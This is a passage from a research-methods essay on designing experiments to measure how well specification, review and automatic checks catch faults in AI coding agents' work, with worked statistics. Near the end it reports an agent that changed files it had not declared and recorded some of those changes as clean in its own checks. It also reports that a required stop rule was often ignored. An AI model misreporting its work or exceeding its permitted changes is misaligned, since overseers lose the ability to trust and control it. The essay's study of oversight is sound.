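Planted faults can also favour a particular method. *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026) compares a set of automatic checks with a general AI reviewer on 27 faults planted by the checks' developers. The checks found all 27 and the AI reviewer found 11. But 14 of the faults concerned style conventions or generated code, most of which a reviewer of the text could hardly see. The AI reviewer found only two of those, and nine of the other 13. Excluding the 14 faults would therefore raise its detection rate from 41% to 69%. The choice of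 faults gave Zietsman's tests a similar advantage.

A fairer method is to have people with no stake in the result choose the faults, preferably from records of past incidents, and to decide in advance what proportion of each kind to include. Some faults should be in the instructions rather than in the agent's work. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) includes both kinds in a user study of agents that carry out office tasks. In one task, the agent accepts a fictional place on a CV as a European location. In another, the prompt mixes up which group of articles should go to Slack and which to a spreadsheet. Participants in the four-group experiment would need another source for the correct rule, such as a conversation with a colleague, because they can't recognise a wrong instruction without knowing what was intended.

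Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change. In the refund feature, it might change "at most 30 days" to "less than 30 days". A test detects a mutant if it gives a different result on the mutant than on the original, as a test of a return on day 30 would here. The score leaves out mutants that behave exactly like the original. If 20 of 120 mutants are equivalent and the tests detect 75 of the other 100, the mutation score is 75%.

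*An Empirical Framework for Comparing Effectiveness of Testing and Property-Based Formal Analysis* (Bradbury, Cordy and Dingel, 2005) proposes using this score to compare tests with formal properties. Researchers would try both on the same mutants and also calculate the time needed per mutant detected. The paper has only preliminary results from two programs, and it measures computing time, whereas a supervisor would want to know how many minutes people spent writing the tests or properties. If the 75 detections took 50 minutes of writing, each took 40 seconds.

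Mutation testing assumes that the original program is correct. If the refund code is missing a required time limit, the tool has no limit to alter, so even a perfect mutation score would not reveal the omission. Researchers can avoid this problem by mutating a complete specification instead, for example by deleting the sentence that sets a 30-day refund limit, and recording whether the supervisor notices the gap before or after the agent builds from it.

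### Estimating faults that nobody found

Capture-recapture estimates the number of undiscovered faults from the overlap between the faults that different reviewers find. Biologists use it to estimate animal populations by marking the animals they catch, releasing them and seeing how many marked animals turn up in the next catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates its first use in software inspections to 1992.

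Suppose one reviewer finds 30 faults, another finds 20, and 12 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40%. If that reviewer also found 40% of all the faults, there are 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50. In general,

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of faults each reviewer found and *m* is the number they share. Together they found 30 + 20 − 12 = 38 different faults, so an estimated 12 remain.

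That estimate is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. A standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 38 to 61 total faults, so 0 to 23 could remain. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, recommend reporting such intervals because most research had given only single numbers.

The estimate is too low when both reviewers tend to find the same easy faults. Suppose there are 100 faults, and two reviewers each catch 90% of the easier half and 30% of the harder half. Each finds 60, and on average 45 of those are found by both. The formula gives 60 × 60 / 45 = 80 faults. The reviewers have found 75 between them, so the estimate implies that five remain, but 25 do.

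Other formulas allow for some faults being harder to find than others. According to Ahrefors and colleagues, most evaluations recommend one called the jackknife. With two reviewers, its simplest version adds half the number of faults that only one of them found. In the last example that gives 75 + 15 = 90, which is closer but still too low. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four reviewers, no formula was accurate enough and the underestimate was substantial.

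Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found underestimates and improved them with a correction based on experience. But *A comprehensive evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating software defect content* (2000) tried calibrating estimates with the errors from earlier inspections and found both theoretical and empirical problems with this approach. It is safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

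Capture-recapture can be applied to specifications as well as code. Walia and Carver (2008), in *Evaluation of capture-recapture models for estimating the abundance of naturally-occurring defects*, used it on requirements documents that students later built software from. But if no reviewer could know about the 30-day limit, its absence from the specification won't affect any reviewer's list of faults or the overlap between lists. The method can estimate only how many more faults similar reviewers might find, so it can't replace interviewing the owner.

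### How many tasks the experiment needs

If 20% of tasks have an escaped fault with one use of the time and 12% with the other, the number of tasks needed in each group is about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two escape rates. The factor 7.85 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% power) at the 5% significance level. With rates of 0.20 and 0.12, the formula gives 326 tasks per group, and a slightly more exact version gives 329. Four groups of 330 make 1,320 tasks and take about 1,045 hours of participants' time. If two auditors each spend an hour on every task, the audit takes another 2,640 hours.

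Measuring rarer faults takes a larger experiment. To distinguish a conduct fault rate of 5% from one of 3%, researchers would need about 1,500 tasks per group. A realistic experiment would therefore give a clear result for the total number of escaped faults before it could show much about each kind.

The number of tasks needed also grows if each person does several in the same group, because results from the same person tend to be similar. It is multiplied by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of tasks per person and *r* is the correlation between results from the same person. With eight tasks each and a correlation of 0.1, the factor is 1.7, and each group needs about 560 tasks from 70 people.

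Tasks from the same repository also resemble each other. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) measured how long pull requests took to resolve. In its models, differences between repositories accounted for roughly 30% of the variation for agents' changes and 15% for people's. If escaped faults cluster as strongly as the agents' resolution times, ten tasks from one repository provide less information about software in general than three tasks from separate repositories. The researchers should recruit many repositories and assign tasks within each one to all four groups.

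Running the agent repeatedly on the same task can't make up for having few tasks. Kwon compared versions of AI review on eight pieces of code with planted faults, running each version three times on each piece. Reviewing the code twice found the fault in 22 of 24 runs, compared with 14 of 24 for reviewing it once. If the runs were independent, a difference at least this large would arise by chance with probability 0.017. But repeated runs on the same code usually gave the same result, and counting each piece of code as one observation raised the probability to 0.0625, which is not statistically significant.

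Double review did better on five pieces of code, single review did better on none, and the rest were tied. If the two were equally good, the chance of all five untied results going the same way would be 2 × (½)⁵ = 6.25%. A sixth result in the same direction would have lowered this to 3.1%, while more runs on the tied pieces might have changed nothing.

### Earlier checks, uneven skills and newer models

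The first check finds the easy faults, as proof on the specification did in the SHOLIS project. The experiment should therefore use the automatic checks that teams use, keep them the same in all groups, and report what they caught. Researchers can compare two checks by giving both the same saved copy of the work or by randomizing their order.

If the participants are programmers who review code every week but have never written acceptance criteria, the result will partly reflect their training, so everyone should practise both before the experiment starts. Having each person work in all four groups cancels out differences in general ability, but what someone learns while specifying one task may improve their next five-minute request. Assigning each person to a single group avoids this carry-over but requires a larger sample, so researchers should run a pilot to measure how strong the effect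 is.

Asking participants which method worked better isn't enough to show which one catches more failures. In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, a new display made people more confident without making them meaningfully more accurate.

Where human effort helps most may also change with the next model. METR's trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. For some of the same developers in the later trial, METR estimated that AI reduced their time by 18%, but the interval ran from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase, and METR considers those data unreliable. Similarly, an agent that makes fewer implementation faults could reverse the ranking of specification and review even if people's skills stay the same.

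The experiment will stay useful for longer if the researchers publish the number of faults of each kind and the miss rates, as well as which method caught more failures. They should also keep the requests, specifications and hidden tests, so that a new agent can build from the same specifications without taking more of the participants' time. The review results are harder to update because people would have to examine the new agent's code.

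### What a company can learn from its own records

A company can start by recording every escaped fault and asking the person who set the task three questions. Did the result break a written rule? If not, did it break an unwritten rule that somebody already knew? Did the agent do anything it wasn't allowed to do while working? If 12 of 20 escaped faults are intent faults, their share is 60%, with a 95% interval of roughly 36% to 81%, so a sample this small gives only a rough idea of the mix of faults.

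Review records help estimate the share of intent faults that reviewers catch. If reviewers found eight during the same period, they caught at most 8 of 20, or 40%, and a smaller share if other intent faults escaped unnoticed.

Auditing a sample of accepted work can reveal some of the failures that were missed. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that if 2% of the work is defective, a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. It helps to sample risky work at a higher rate and then scale each group's results to its full size. Suppose a company audits 50 of 900 routine changes and finds one faulty, and 50 of 100 payment changes and finds ten. It can estimate 18 faulty routine changes and 20 faulty payment changes, or 3.8% of all 1,000. Without the scaling, the estimate would be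 11%.

Abdo and Brom give an idea of how much existing logs contain. They examined nine features from seven of their own projects, where an agent compared the files after each block of tasks with the list of files it was allowed to change. The agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Most came from Abdo and Brom's own requests during the work or from other programs writing files. The rules required work to stop each time, but it stopped in only four cases. In the four projects with surviving review reports, the first AI review found faults serious enough to block 15 of 20 documents, such as specifications and plans.

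These records show that a stop rule was often ignored, which a company could act on at once. They don't show how many faults escaped, because the agent judged its own checks and recorded some other undeclared changes as clean, and reports were missing for 21 of 132 known reviews. There was also no comparison group, so nobody can tell how the work would have gone without the checks.

The same limitation applies to a company that compares tasks with long and short specifications. People tend to specify difficult work more carefully, so the tasks with long specifications may have more escaped faults even if the specifications help. The company could remove this bias by tossing a coin to decide whether each task gets an extra half hour of specification or of review. But a team that completes 20 suitable tasks a month would need 33 months to collect 330 for each group, and would probably have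 changed its agent several times by then. Several companies would have to pool their tasks to get an answer while it still applied.
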